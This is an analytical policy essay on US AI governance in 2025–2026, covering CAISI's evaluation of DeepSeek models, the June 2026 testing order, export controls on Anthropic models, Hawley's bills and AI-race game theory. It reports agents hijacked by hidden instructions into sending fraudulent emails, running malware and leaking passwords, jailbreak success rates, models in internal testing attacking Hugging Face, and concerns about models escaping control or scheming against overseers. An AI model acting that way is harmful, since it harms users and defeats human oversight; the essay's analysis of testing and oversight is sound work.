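CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek's models on 30 September 2025. Trump's AI Action Plan had ordered CAISI to study frontier models from China and publish the results. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the testers ran three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies.

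| Subject | Main result |
|---|---|
| Software engineering and hacking tasks | The best American model solved over 20% more tasks than V3.1, DeepSeek's best |
| Cost | One American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance |
| Hijacking | R1-0528 was 12 times more likely than American frontier models to obey malicious instructions that diverted it from the user's task |
| Jailbreaking | With a common trick for getting past refusals, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for American models |
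| Political content | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American ones |

The hijacking result is the most useful one for a company choosing a model. An agent, a model that carries out tasks with other software, may read an email or web page in which an attacker has hidden instructions. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malware and handed over passwords. American models did better on this test, which is a good reason to be careful with DeepSeek.

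The jailbreaking result is harder to interpret. Anyone can download DeepSeek's weights and train the refusals out of them, so a determined criminal does not need a jailbreak. The same is true of OpenAI's gpt-oss, which is also downloadable. The 94% figure is therefore better evidence about DeepSeek as an online service than about what the spread of its weights makes possible.

The economic results are also less decisive than they look. Solving "over 20% more tasks" could mean 60 out of 100 against 50, or 60 against 40. The cost comparison involves only one American model, so it doesn't show that American models are cheaper in general. NIST lists adoption as one of the areas where DeepSeek lags, but it also reports that downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

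Lutnick drew a broader conclusion than the tests could support. He said they showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested models from only one foreign developer, a Chinese company. NIST's main findings also don't include a backdoor, although Lutnick had told CAISI to look for them. The measurements may be sound, but a testing body will find it harder to persuade foreigners that it is neutral when its minister uses its results to promote domestic products.

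### Whether the new name saved the institute

By May 2026 CAISI had more access to unreleased models than before the change. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said CAISI had renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit the Action Plan. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers often supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure capabilities the safeguards would otherwise hide. The agreements also allow testing in classified facilities. The interagency group from the Biden years had grown to more than ten agencies.

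The new agreements are good evidence that the institution survived, but weaker evidence that its new name saved it. They came 11 months after the renaming, when officials had a more immediate reason to want them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed the White House, and the administration was reportedly considering compulsory reviews. The body might have gained new work even if it were still called the Safety Institute, provided the administration had not already closed it. The new name probably mattered most in 2025, when it let Trump's officials keep a body created under Biden without appearing to.

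CAISI's leadership has been much less stable than its testing. In spring 2026 the administration forced out its director, Collin Burns, after four days. He had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI and had given up Anthropic shares to take the job, but White House officials reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic, with which the government was in dispute. Describing CAISI's work as national security evidently did not protect him. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

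CAISI had no basis in law as of May 2026. Legislators had proposed bills to make it permanent, but none had passed, and Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted to give compulsory testing to the Energy Department instead. Without a law, another commerce secretary could reshape the institute by announcement, as one did in 2025.

### The executive order of June 2026

When Trump ordered a new system for testing frontier models, he gave the main decisions to other agencies. His order of 2 June, published as Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), works as follows:

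1. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency develop a classified way of measuring how well models can hack.
2. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners.
4. Developers and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of important infrastructure can find and repair weaknesses early.

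The order doesn't mention CAISI. Commerce takes part through NIST's director, whom the lead agencies must consult on the design. But he is not among the officials the NSA's director must consult before deciding whether a model qualifies. This is awkward for anyone who promoted testing as a security task, because that argument gives the government a good reason to hand the work to its security agencies.

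The scheme is voluntary, and the order says nothing in the section on testing authorises a compulsory licence for releasing models. On 3 August the White House said it had finished the framework, but it did not publish the text, the measurements or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The White House accord of 29 September is also voluntary.

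In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. She proposes that federally funded research centres assess the models and that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners. The government has some reason for secrecy, because a public hacking test could show attackers what to practise and let developers train their models to pass. But it could keep the test questions secret and still let independent experts with security clearances check its judgment.

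### Export controls on two American models

Ten days after Trump signed this voluntary order, Commerce used its export powers to restrict two models that Anthropic had already released. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that a letter received on 12 June barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5 without a licence. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

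The government did not publish the letter. Commerce regularly sends chip exporters such private notices, known as "is-informed" letters, as Just Security explains, but it had never sent one this broad. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that Commerce had sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026), and Jeffrey Kessler of BIS defended it before a House committee. On 26 June Lutnick sent another letter allowing "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 (Washington Examiner, *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*), but it didn't lift the restriction on Fable 5. For a time, then, Commerce used export controls to decide who could use an American model.

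It did so on doubtful legal grounds. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, identifies several problems:

- Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology.
- In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had treated remote use of software as outside the export rules when the user receives no technology or source code. Anthropic's customers use its models remotely.
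- Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it.
- One of the cited rules concerns military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but the restriction covered foreigners everywhere.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the letter.

The evidence for the decision is also unclear. Anthropic says officials gave it only a verbal description of a narrow way around Fable's safeguards, which was to ask the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It also says OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same minor flaws without any workaround. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this account, but the government hasn't published anything to check it against. According to S&P Global (2026), when a member of Congress asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler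 replied that this was a job for CAISI. If CAISI's work did support the decision, its tests can now lead to a ban, and developers may become more reluctant to hand over models without safeguards.

Four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), asked whether other public models had the same abilities, whether Commerce had tested them to the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to restore access. One of the four, Ted Lieu, was later a sponsor of the shutdown bill, which is consistent with the letter's questions. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence.

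Kessler told the committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they ignored the June order. That puts some pressure on companies to follow the voluntary framework. Yet Commerce has not turned the letter into a general rule. Its November rule on remote computing deals with chips and data centres, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule formally removed the export control on model weights in Biden's worldwide licensing scheme. The government had never enforced that scheme, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Developers therefore have less published law to consult than in early 2025, and they have more reason to worry that Commerce will restrict them by private letter.

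### What security testing can miss

Supporters of the security framing can point out that hacking tests are useful to both safety advocates and China hawks, since a model that can break into a well-defended network could also use that ability to escape control. The government also has access to models without their safeguards, which university researchers rarely do. If the institute would otherwise have been closed in 2025, narrowing its mandate was a good compromise.

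But testing what a model can do when asked doesn't show what it will do unasked, which is the question the Hugging Face attack raised. That requires observing how a model behaves when it detects no monitoring, or when its instructions conflict with its goal. Neither Lutnick's list nor the June order requires such tests, although CAISI may do some of them anyway.

Timing is another weakness. Under the June order, a developer may ask the government to assess a model still in development, but the period of government access is tied to the planned release. The models that attacked Hugging Face were still in internal testing. Inspections designed to keep a finished product away from foreign hackers can easily come too late to prevent an attack like that.

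Comparison with China can also lower the standard that American models have to meet. In the DeepSeek evaluation, a common trick got American models to answer 8% of openly malicious requests, or about one in twelve, which looks reassuring only beside DeepSeek's 94%. An aircraft regulator would not approve an unsafe plane because a foreign one crashed more often. The June order could avoid this problem because it calls for a fixed threshold, but outsiders can't tell whether the NSA has set it cautiously.

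Britain also adopted the word "security" but still considers loss of control, so the word alone does not explain all of this. The Commerce Department could add loss of control to CAISI's instructions in a single line, and the China hawks would lose nothing.

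## The populist right, decoupling from China and frontier AI risk bills

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wants the Energy Department to examine frontier models before companies release them. He has also proposed cutting American AI off from China almost entirely. Hawley belongs to the populist right, conservatives who distrust global trade, big business and above all the technology industry. Safety advocates have found Republican allies in this group who, unlike many China hawks, are also willing to regulate American AI companies.

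### The decoupling bill

Hawley introduced his first bill on 29 January 2025, just after DeepSeek's cheap new model had caused American technology shares to fall sharply. His office's *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025) quotes him as saying that "every dollar and gig of data that flows into Chinese AI" would ultimately serve China against the United States. The U.S. Senate's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025) contains three bans.

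| What the bill forbids | Start of the ban | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Importing AI technology or intellectual property made in China, or exporting any to China | 180 days after enactment | The penalties of the Export Control Reform Act, which for wilful violations go up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine |
| Doing AI research in China, or with or for a Chinese university, company or government body, or exchanging research information with one | No delay stated | Fines of up to $100 million for organisations and $1 million for individuals, and loss of federal licences, contracts and grants |
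| Holding a stake in, or lending to, a Chinese AI company that supports the military, helps develop surveillance or has a part in human rights abuses | One year after enactment | The penalties of the emergency economic powers law, also up to 20 years and $1 million |

The research ban covers every Chinese university and company, whether or not it works with the army. Violating the ban would become an aggravated felony under immigration law, for which the government can deport even permanent residents.

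The bill soon became known as a threat to ordinary users. DigiAlps, a technology website, warned of 20 years in jail for accessing Chinese AI models. The warning is exaggerated but has some basis in the text. The prison term applies to wilful imports, and it is unclear from the bill whether downloading DeepSeek's weights counts as importing them. Typing a question into DeepSeek's website would be harder to call an import. The research offence carries fines but no prison term.

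*The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* (Gupta and Reddie, 2025) argues that the bill would damage American research more than Chinese research. Its definition of AI includes any software that uses computation to "determine outcomes" or interact with people, which covers search engines and weather forecasts. PyTorch, the most popular software for building neural networks, contains code by engineers at Chinese companies, so its American users might be importing Chinese technology. A researcher who posted code publicly would be exporting it if someone at a Chinese university downloaded it. Basic research that scientists mean to publish has long been exempt from export rules, and the bill would end that exemption.

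They also report that 19% of American AI papers have a Chinese co-author, while only 10% of Chinese papers have an American one. Both percentages count the same joint papers, so they differ because China publishes nearly twice as many papers overall. They take the gap as a sign that Americans seek out Chinese partners more often, which the figures don't show. The ban would still disrupt a larger share of American research than of Chinese research.

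The research ban has a drawback for safety advocates because it makes no exception for safety research. An American who worked with a Beijing university on keeping AI under human control would commit the same offence as one who helped the university build a stronger model.

Gupta and Reddie expected the bill to fail without major changes. PolicySoup's *S. 321 (119th) Bill Overview* still listed it with the Judiciary Committee in July 2026.

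### The testing bill

Hawley introduced his second bill on 29 September 2025 with Richard Blumenthal, Connecticut Democrat. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would work as follows:

1. It covers any AI system whose training took more than 10^26 operations.
2. The Energy Department sets up a testing programme within 90 days. Developers must take part and, if the department asks, hand over code, training data and model weights.
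3. Testers estimate how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The list includes loss of control, scheming against human overseers, use as a weapon by a foreign adversary, and serious harm to civil liberties or the labour market.
4. Nobody may release a covered system without meeting these duties. The fine is at least $1 million a day.
5. Within 360 days the department sends Congress a plan for permanent oversight, and it updates the plan every year. The programme ends after seven years unless Congress renews it.

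The threshold is high enough that only a large company could reach it in 2025. Running at 40% of their top speed in 8-bit arithmetic, 15,000 Nvidia H100s would take a little over three months to perform 10^26 operations. But better methods let developers get the same abilities from less computing power, so dangerous models could eventually fall below the threshold. The Energy Department could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to enact a resolution approving it.

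The bill requires a company to take part in the department's testing and supply what the department requests, but the company may then release a model that did badly. The text doesn't mention approval, although Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, describes the bill as requiring the department's "testing and approval" before release. However, the bill doesn't define taking part, so the department could delay a model by saying that its tests were unfinished and that the company was therefore not yet complying.

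Some of the definitions would make the results hard to use. Loss of control includes any case in which a system "behaves contrary to its instruction", which would cover a chatbot that writes 300 words when asked for 200. It is also hard to see how a laboratory test could measure the likelihood that one model will erode the labour market.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, responded enthusiastically to the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025). The paper praises the bill for taking superintelligence seriously enough to list nationalisation among the options the department should study. But it argues that the permanent plan should cover international agreements, and that companies should disclose systems before training them or using them internally. The lack of early disclosure looks worse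 now that models still in internal testing have attacked Hugging Face. The bill may reach a little further than the paper suggests, because a company counts as a developer once it takes steps to start a training run. The department could then demand information before a release, but only if it knew about the model.

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and did not come to a vote. In September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders to bring it to the floor, writing that attacks by swarms of AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Speaker Mike Johnson planned no action on AI before the election and that Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce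 it.

### Why one senator wrote both

A conventional China hawk might oppose the testing bill because it could slow American companies down. Two of Hawley's Republican colleagues came close to making this argument at a hearing he chaired on 30 September 2026. Rick Scott of Florida said the Chinese Communist Party "wants to destroy our way of life", so the United States had to stay competitive in AI. Joni Ernst of Iowa also didn't want to fall behind China, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

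Hawley is at least as hostile to China, but he doesn't trust the companies that would win the race. His decoupling bill would stop them from running AI laboratories in China, as Microsoft does. His office presented the testing bill as a response to growing, unchecked risks from "Big Tech companies" (Senator Hawley's office's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025)). Both bills would restrict large American companies in the name of the national interest.

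The other motive is fear that AI will replace people, first at work and perhaps in general. This is why the bill lists harm to the labour market alongside loss of control. American Compass, the think tank that joined safety advocates in the 2025 letter on chips, also wants economic policy to put American workers first.

MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that Hawley didn't know whether AI threatened humanity's existence, the danger that matters most to safety advocates. He complained about executives who talk about the end of the world but add "don't blame us", and said AI agents were products whose makers should pay for the damage the agents cause. He and the Democrat Chris Murphy have a bill that would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The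 threat of lawsuits could make companies more careful, but it is weakest against the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns.

### The National Conservatism conference and Humans First

Similar fears were prominent in September 2025 at the National Conservatism conference in Washington, an annual meeting of nationalist and religious conservatives. Hawley spoke there about AI and American workers. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist who is active among effective altruists and believes that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, also spoke. Speakers attacked the AI industry for destroying jobs, suppressing conservative opinions, addicting children and wanting to merge humans with machines, which some speakers regarded as an affront to God. Miller warned that a universal basic income, which some in the industry propose for people who lose their jobs to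 AI, would amount to communism.

Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist and the host of the podcast *War Room*, is the best-known member of this circle. He has called AI "the most dangerous technology in the history of mankind", as quoted in The Standard's *As Trump cheerleads for AI some in MAGA world fret*. Joe Allen spent five years covering the merging of humans and machines for the podcast, then left to help start Humans First, which began holding public meetings against the AI industry in early 2026.

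In March, a reporter from Spitfire News attended a Humans First meeting in Manhattan, where all three speakers had a background in left-wing organising. Allen, who voted for Trump, sat at the back. The organisers called the group nonpartisan and asked politicians to refuse money from 11 AI companies. That month in Florida, Amy Kremer, a co-founder of Women for Trump, led members to the office of the state's House speaker to demand a vote on Governor Ron DeSantis's AI bill. By May the group was calling itself a conservative social movement, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*. The group presents the same cause differently to each audience, much as safety advocates do when they talk to China hawks.

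Safety organisations are openly behind much of this activity. An organiser told Spitfire News that the Center for AI Safety had incubated Humans First, which had since become independent. The Future of Life Institute announced Protect What's Human, a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation, on its website in March 2026. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which calls for independent safety standards and no industry influence over the rules, sends readers who want to join its mailing list to that campaign's site.

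| Initiative | Who is behind it | Some of the supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, announced it | Bannon, Beck, the union federation AFL-CIO, the conservative Institute for Family Studies |
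| Letter to Trump on testing, May 2026 | Humans First | Bannon, Kremer, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, about three dozen church leaders |

The May letter had more than 60 signatories, all of whom Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes as loyal allies of the president. They asked Trump to require testing and government approval of potentially dangerous models before release, and compared such models to nuclear materials and aircraft. Steinhauser is the clearest link to the hawks, because a month later he signed their letter asking Congress to tighten the chip controls.

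The signatories did not get what they wanted. On 21 May Trump abruptly cancelled the signing of an order that was only voluntary, and Fortune (2026) credits technology billionaires with persuading him. The next day, the Future of Life Institute released a poll in which 79% of Republican voters favoured government testing before release. The institute had an interest in that result, and respondents could support testing without having to pay for it. The order that Trump signed on 2 June was also voluntary. The institute's president called it an important step but said that "voluntary frameworks are not enough" (Future of Life Institute's *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026)). After the attack on Hugging Face, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published a letter asking the administration to investigate and then to follow the June order with a "clear rules-based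 process" for assessing the most advanced systems.

### The charge that safety donors built the movement

The dominant view in the White House, according to Axios, is that the United States will win the AI race by regulating lightly and removing most state laws on AI. David Sacks, who led AI policy there, accused Anthropic in 2025 of frightening people to get rules that would suit it. Technology investors who support Trump mostly side with Sacks.

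Pro-Trump commentators have called the conservative critics of AI a front. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* says two employees of the Center for AI Safety incorporated Humans First without publicizing that they worked at the center, which had received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It concludes that effective altruists built Humans First to win conservative support for censoring AI.

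The first part of this is largely right. The organiser's account also traces the group to the Center for AI Safety, a Washington-minded non-profit that incubated it, so the movement did not arise spontaneously. But the article doesn't show how much of the $12 million, if any, went to Humans First, or who funds it now. Its evidence for a censorship plot is even weaker, because the letter to Trump is about weapons, infrastructure and financial markets, and doesn't ask the government to control opinions.

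The article also concedes that Bannon and Beck may be sincere, and says the organisers "harvested" views that the two men already held. That seems to describe most political coalitions. Bannon had been warning his audience about AI and jobs for more than a year before the letter. Donors can pay for meetings and staff, but they would have found it hard to create Hawley's quarrel with the technology companies.

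A second article, The Dossier's *Bernie's Beijing Panel and the Horseshoe AI Doomers*, accuses the movement of serving China. It connects Bannon, Allen and Tegmark with Senator Bernie Sanders, who had held an online discussion with Tegmark and two Chinese experts, one of them the chair of an official committee on AI governance. An American slowdown could help Beijing if Chinese companies kept going, but a public discussion isn't evidence that anyone takes orders from Beijing. Steinhauser also signed the hawks' letter, which shows that some of the movement's leading figures want tighter restrictions on China.

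The left suspects nearly the opposite. Spitfire News recalls that critics called the Center for AI Safety and similar groups a "smokescreen" for the largest AI companies, which the groups disputed. Hawley worries similarly about the companies themselves and rejects any law that would let them write the rules.

### What safety advocates risk with these partners

After the National Conservatism conference, safety advocates argued online about whether to ally with the speakers. Doubters pointed out that most of the speakers' complaints had nothing to do with losing control of AI, and that people who wanted to leave the United Nations were unlikely to agree to joint control of computing power with China. Some also thought that conservatives who resented chatbots for taking the other side in the culture war would lose interest if the chatbots changed their opinions. Others answered that allies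 don't have to agree about everything. They didn't much care why someone wanted to stop companies from building superintelligence, and they noted that conservatives were in power.

The doubters are right that the partners can want incompatible things. Hawley said "no, no, no" to proposals that would exempt AI companies from antitrust law and let them work together. A safety advocate may want to allow some of that cooperation, because companies that agree to delay a dangerous system could otherwise be sued for colluding. The Florida bill that Humans First supports would require parental permission for a child to use a companion chatbot. It would do little about a model that evades control, and critics fear that enforcing it would mean checking everyone's identity.

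Another risk is that the coalition wins only when its more popular causes are at stake. Its greatest success came in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 against blocking state AI laws. But Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* argues that a measure blocking only laws on extreme risks would probably have passed.

Relying on one senator also has risks. Hawley gave safety researchers a public platform in September 2026, when his subcommittee heard from Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. Hobbhahn said Congress should require evaluations during development and internal use. But Hawley could not persuade his party's leaders to hold a vote, and he will lose the subcommittee chairmanship when the Democrats take over the Senate.

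Hawley may nevertheless become more useful to safety advocates. Lau and colleagues put the new Senate at 56 Democrats to 44 Republicans. Most bills need 60 votes there, so united Democrats will need four Republicans, and overriding a Trump veto would take 11. Hawley is an obvious first choice, but advocates have other possible Republican allies. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has a bill in the House with 11 co-sponsors from both parties. It would let the Commerce Department suspend the development or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which Hawley's testing bill would not.

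## Whether the alliance feeds an AI race

Safety advocates fear a race to build powerful AI, but they have campaigned for bills whose sponsors want to win that race. Critics say the arguments made for those bills make a catastrophe more likely, regardless of what the bills achieve.

### The criticism and the defence

Critics say that an advocate who presents chip controls or model testing as protection against China also tells officials that AI will decide which country is more powerful. Officials who believe this have good reason to fund faster development and to refuse any rule that might slow American companies down. The Chinese government may notice and do the same. Each side then cuts back on safety because it fears the other will get ahead. Researchers call this pressure race dynamics.

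People who disagree about how much to regulate AI can both appeal to the need to stay ahead of China. In Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025), a report on the outlet's own conference, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wants some regulation, says that selling chips to China is "mortgaging our future as a country". Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who wants very little regulation, told the same conference that beating China had to come before efforts to regulate AI.

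Defenders of the alliance reply, as they did over the H200, that export controls lengthen the American lead and so leave time for safety work. In *The urgency of interpretability*, Amodei (2025) worries that models are becoming powerful faster than anyone is learning to understand them. He thinks export controls could create a "security buffer" that gives more time to interpretability researchers, who try to work out what happens inside a model. Elsewhere he lists chip controls among the measures that safety advocates have supported to "preserve optionality", though he also calls these measures "not enough".

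### A model in which both can be right

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a simple mathematical model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

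A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If enmity is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if it is 1, the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If the teams know each other's abilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, the follower has two options. It can accept defeat, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it, or win by setting its own safety level just below *s* − Δ, which is worth about *s* − Δ. Winning is better when *s* is greater than Δ/*e*. The highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the follower a reason to undercut it is therefore Δ/*e*, or complete safety if its lead is at least *e*.

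If the lead is 0.3, the enmity is 0.6 and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, the follower would get 0.32 by accepting defeat, but about 0.5 by cutting its own safety to just under 0.5 and winning. The leader would then have to cut its safety too. The cuts stop when the leader's safety reaches 0.5, because the follower then gets 0.2 whether it accepts defeat or cuts its safety enough to win.

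| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety level (Δ/*e*) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 60% |

If export controls widen the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 and nothing else changes, the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 33%, as the defenders expect. But if the campaign for the controls also raises enmity to 1, the chance of disaster rises to 60%, and everyone is worse off than before. The controls help only if the lead grows by a larger proportion than enmity does. In this example the lead grows by a third, so the benefit disappears if enmity also grows by a third, to 0.8. Computing power gives a rough idea of the lead, but enmity between countries is much harder to measure.

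In the model, every team feels the same enmity, but only the follower's enmity matters in this calculation, because the follower decides whether to take extra risks to avoid losing. If the United States is ahead, the relevant enmity is how much China's leaders would mind an American victory. A speech in Washington about beating China is therefore dangerous mainly if it convinces them that losing would be terrible.

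Armstrong and colleagues also found that more competitors usually make a race more dangerous. Suppose enmity is 1, nobody knows anyone's ability, and ability can vary as much as safety can. The chance of disaster is then 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Controls that keep some Chinese companies out of the race altogether could therefore reduce the danger. But the danger increases when teams know their own and each other's abilities. With two teams, this knowledge raises the average risk from 50% to 67%. Published comparisons such as the government's evaluation of DeepSeek might therefore make the race more dangerous, although Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy also makes it harder to build trust.

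### What the model leaves out

In the model, the leader always takes as many precautions as the competition allows. This assumption rules out what the critics fear, that security framing will make officials refuse restraint even when the competition would allow it.

The model also leaves out change over time, since the teams choose their safety levels once and then one of them wins. In reality, a lead can shrink while the leader is using it, particularly if the controls that created it also encourage the follower to find substitutes. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller model could let teams make decisions over time, give them different levels of enmity and make them uncertain about one another.

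A bigger problem is that the main competitors may not be the United States and China, although most discussions of an AI race treat them that way. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the argument that the race to human-level AI is mostly between American companies. If so, the lead that matters would often be the gap between companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

Suppose, in a variation on the model with invented numbers, that the leading American company is 0.1 ahead of an American rival whose enmity is 0.3, and 0.4 ahead of a Chinese company whose enmity is 0.6. The Chinese company would try to win only if the leader chose a safety level above 0.67, but the American rival would try at anything above 0.33. Taking chips away from the Chinese company would not make the leader any safer, because the leader is cutting corners to stay ahead of its American rival.

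### The case for an American lead and its critics

Amodei made the case for keeping China behind in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek's R1 model helped wipe about 17% off Nvidia's share price. He argued that R1 made export controls more important, although many people took the cheap model as proof that the controls had failed. When training becomes more efficient, companies spend the same money or more on a better model instead of buying fewer chips. DeepSeek's improvements would therefore make every additional chip more useful to China.

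He also thought the improvements were less remarkable than they looked. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year, and that DeepSeek had roughly matched American models seven to ten months older at a cost close to that trend. He runs a competing company, so the conclusion suited him, but he praised DeepSeek's engineers and explained his reasoning.

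Amodei expected that AI smarter than almost all humans would take millions of chips to build and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many chips, the world would be "bipolar", with two countries controlling such AI, and China might take a commanding military lead by putting more of its talent and money into weapons. If it couldn't, the world would be "unipolar" for at least a while, and the American lead might last because AI could help build even better AI.

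The essay describes a world in which the United States and its allies might take a "commanding and long-lasting lead on the global stage", but it doesn't mention using that lead to work on safety. Anyone in Beijing who read this would have good reason not to want to lose. A footnote says that China should still enjoy the medical, scientific and other benefits of powerful AI, and that the only purpose is to prevent military dominance. That promise might reduce hostility if Chinese leaders believed it, but the controls give them little reason to.

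Some effective altruists object to what Leopold Aschenbrenner called "AGI realism", the view that superintelligence is a matter of national security and that America must get there first. They argue that dominance provokes other countries to resist it and is hard to use. In the 1990s the United States was about as dominant as it has ever been, but it could not stop India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons. The objectors also doubt that an American lead would last unless superintelligence is a sudden leap beyond earlier AI. If progress is gradual, China might be only slightly behind, with systems powerful enough to be dangerous.

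They add that officials choose what to treat as a security threat. After DeepSeek's release, safety advocates could have focused on the danger of publishing the weights of very capable models, whoever made them, but much of the alarm was about DeepSeek being Chinese. The objectors don't reject export controls, however, which they consider compatible with trade and scientific cooperation. Some safety advocates can therefore support the alliance's main policy while disliking most of its members' arguments for it.

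In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, criticises a more direct link between the race and recklessness. He calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win. He says this belief depends on three assumptions, all of which he rejects: that a lead in AI lasts, that rules greatly slow companies down, and that going faster makes a country more secure. Against the first, he reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months.

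That figure weakens the case for deregulation, which would give up lasting protection for an advantage of a few months. It also weakens the case of safety advocates who hope to use a lead to work on safety, because the lead may be too short to do much. These advocates can reply that the figure describes finished models, while the controls restrict chips, where the gap was much wider. Amodei expected DeepSeek to fall further behind American companies as they built their next generation of data centres, because the controls would limit its access to chips. But if better methods let Chinese companies keep up with fewer chips, a lead in hardware will give American companies less time than it seems to.

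### Who was already talking about a race

Abiri quotes Vice President Vance, OpenAI and Google, among others, in favour of the Regulation Sacrifice. Companies and officials have used race language for years without help from safety advocates. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives the fullest history of this, drawing on a 2026 study of the race narrative by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim, Coleman Snell and the article's author. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder and also supports other groups that the article criticises, so the criticism is more persuasive than it would be from a political opponent.

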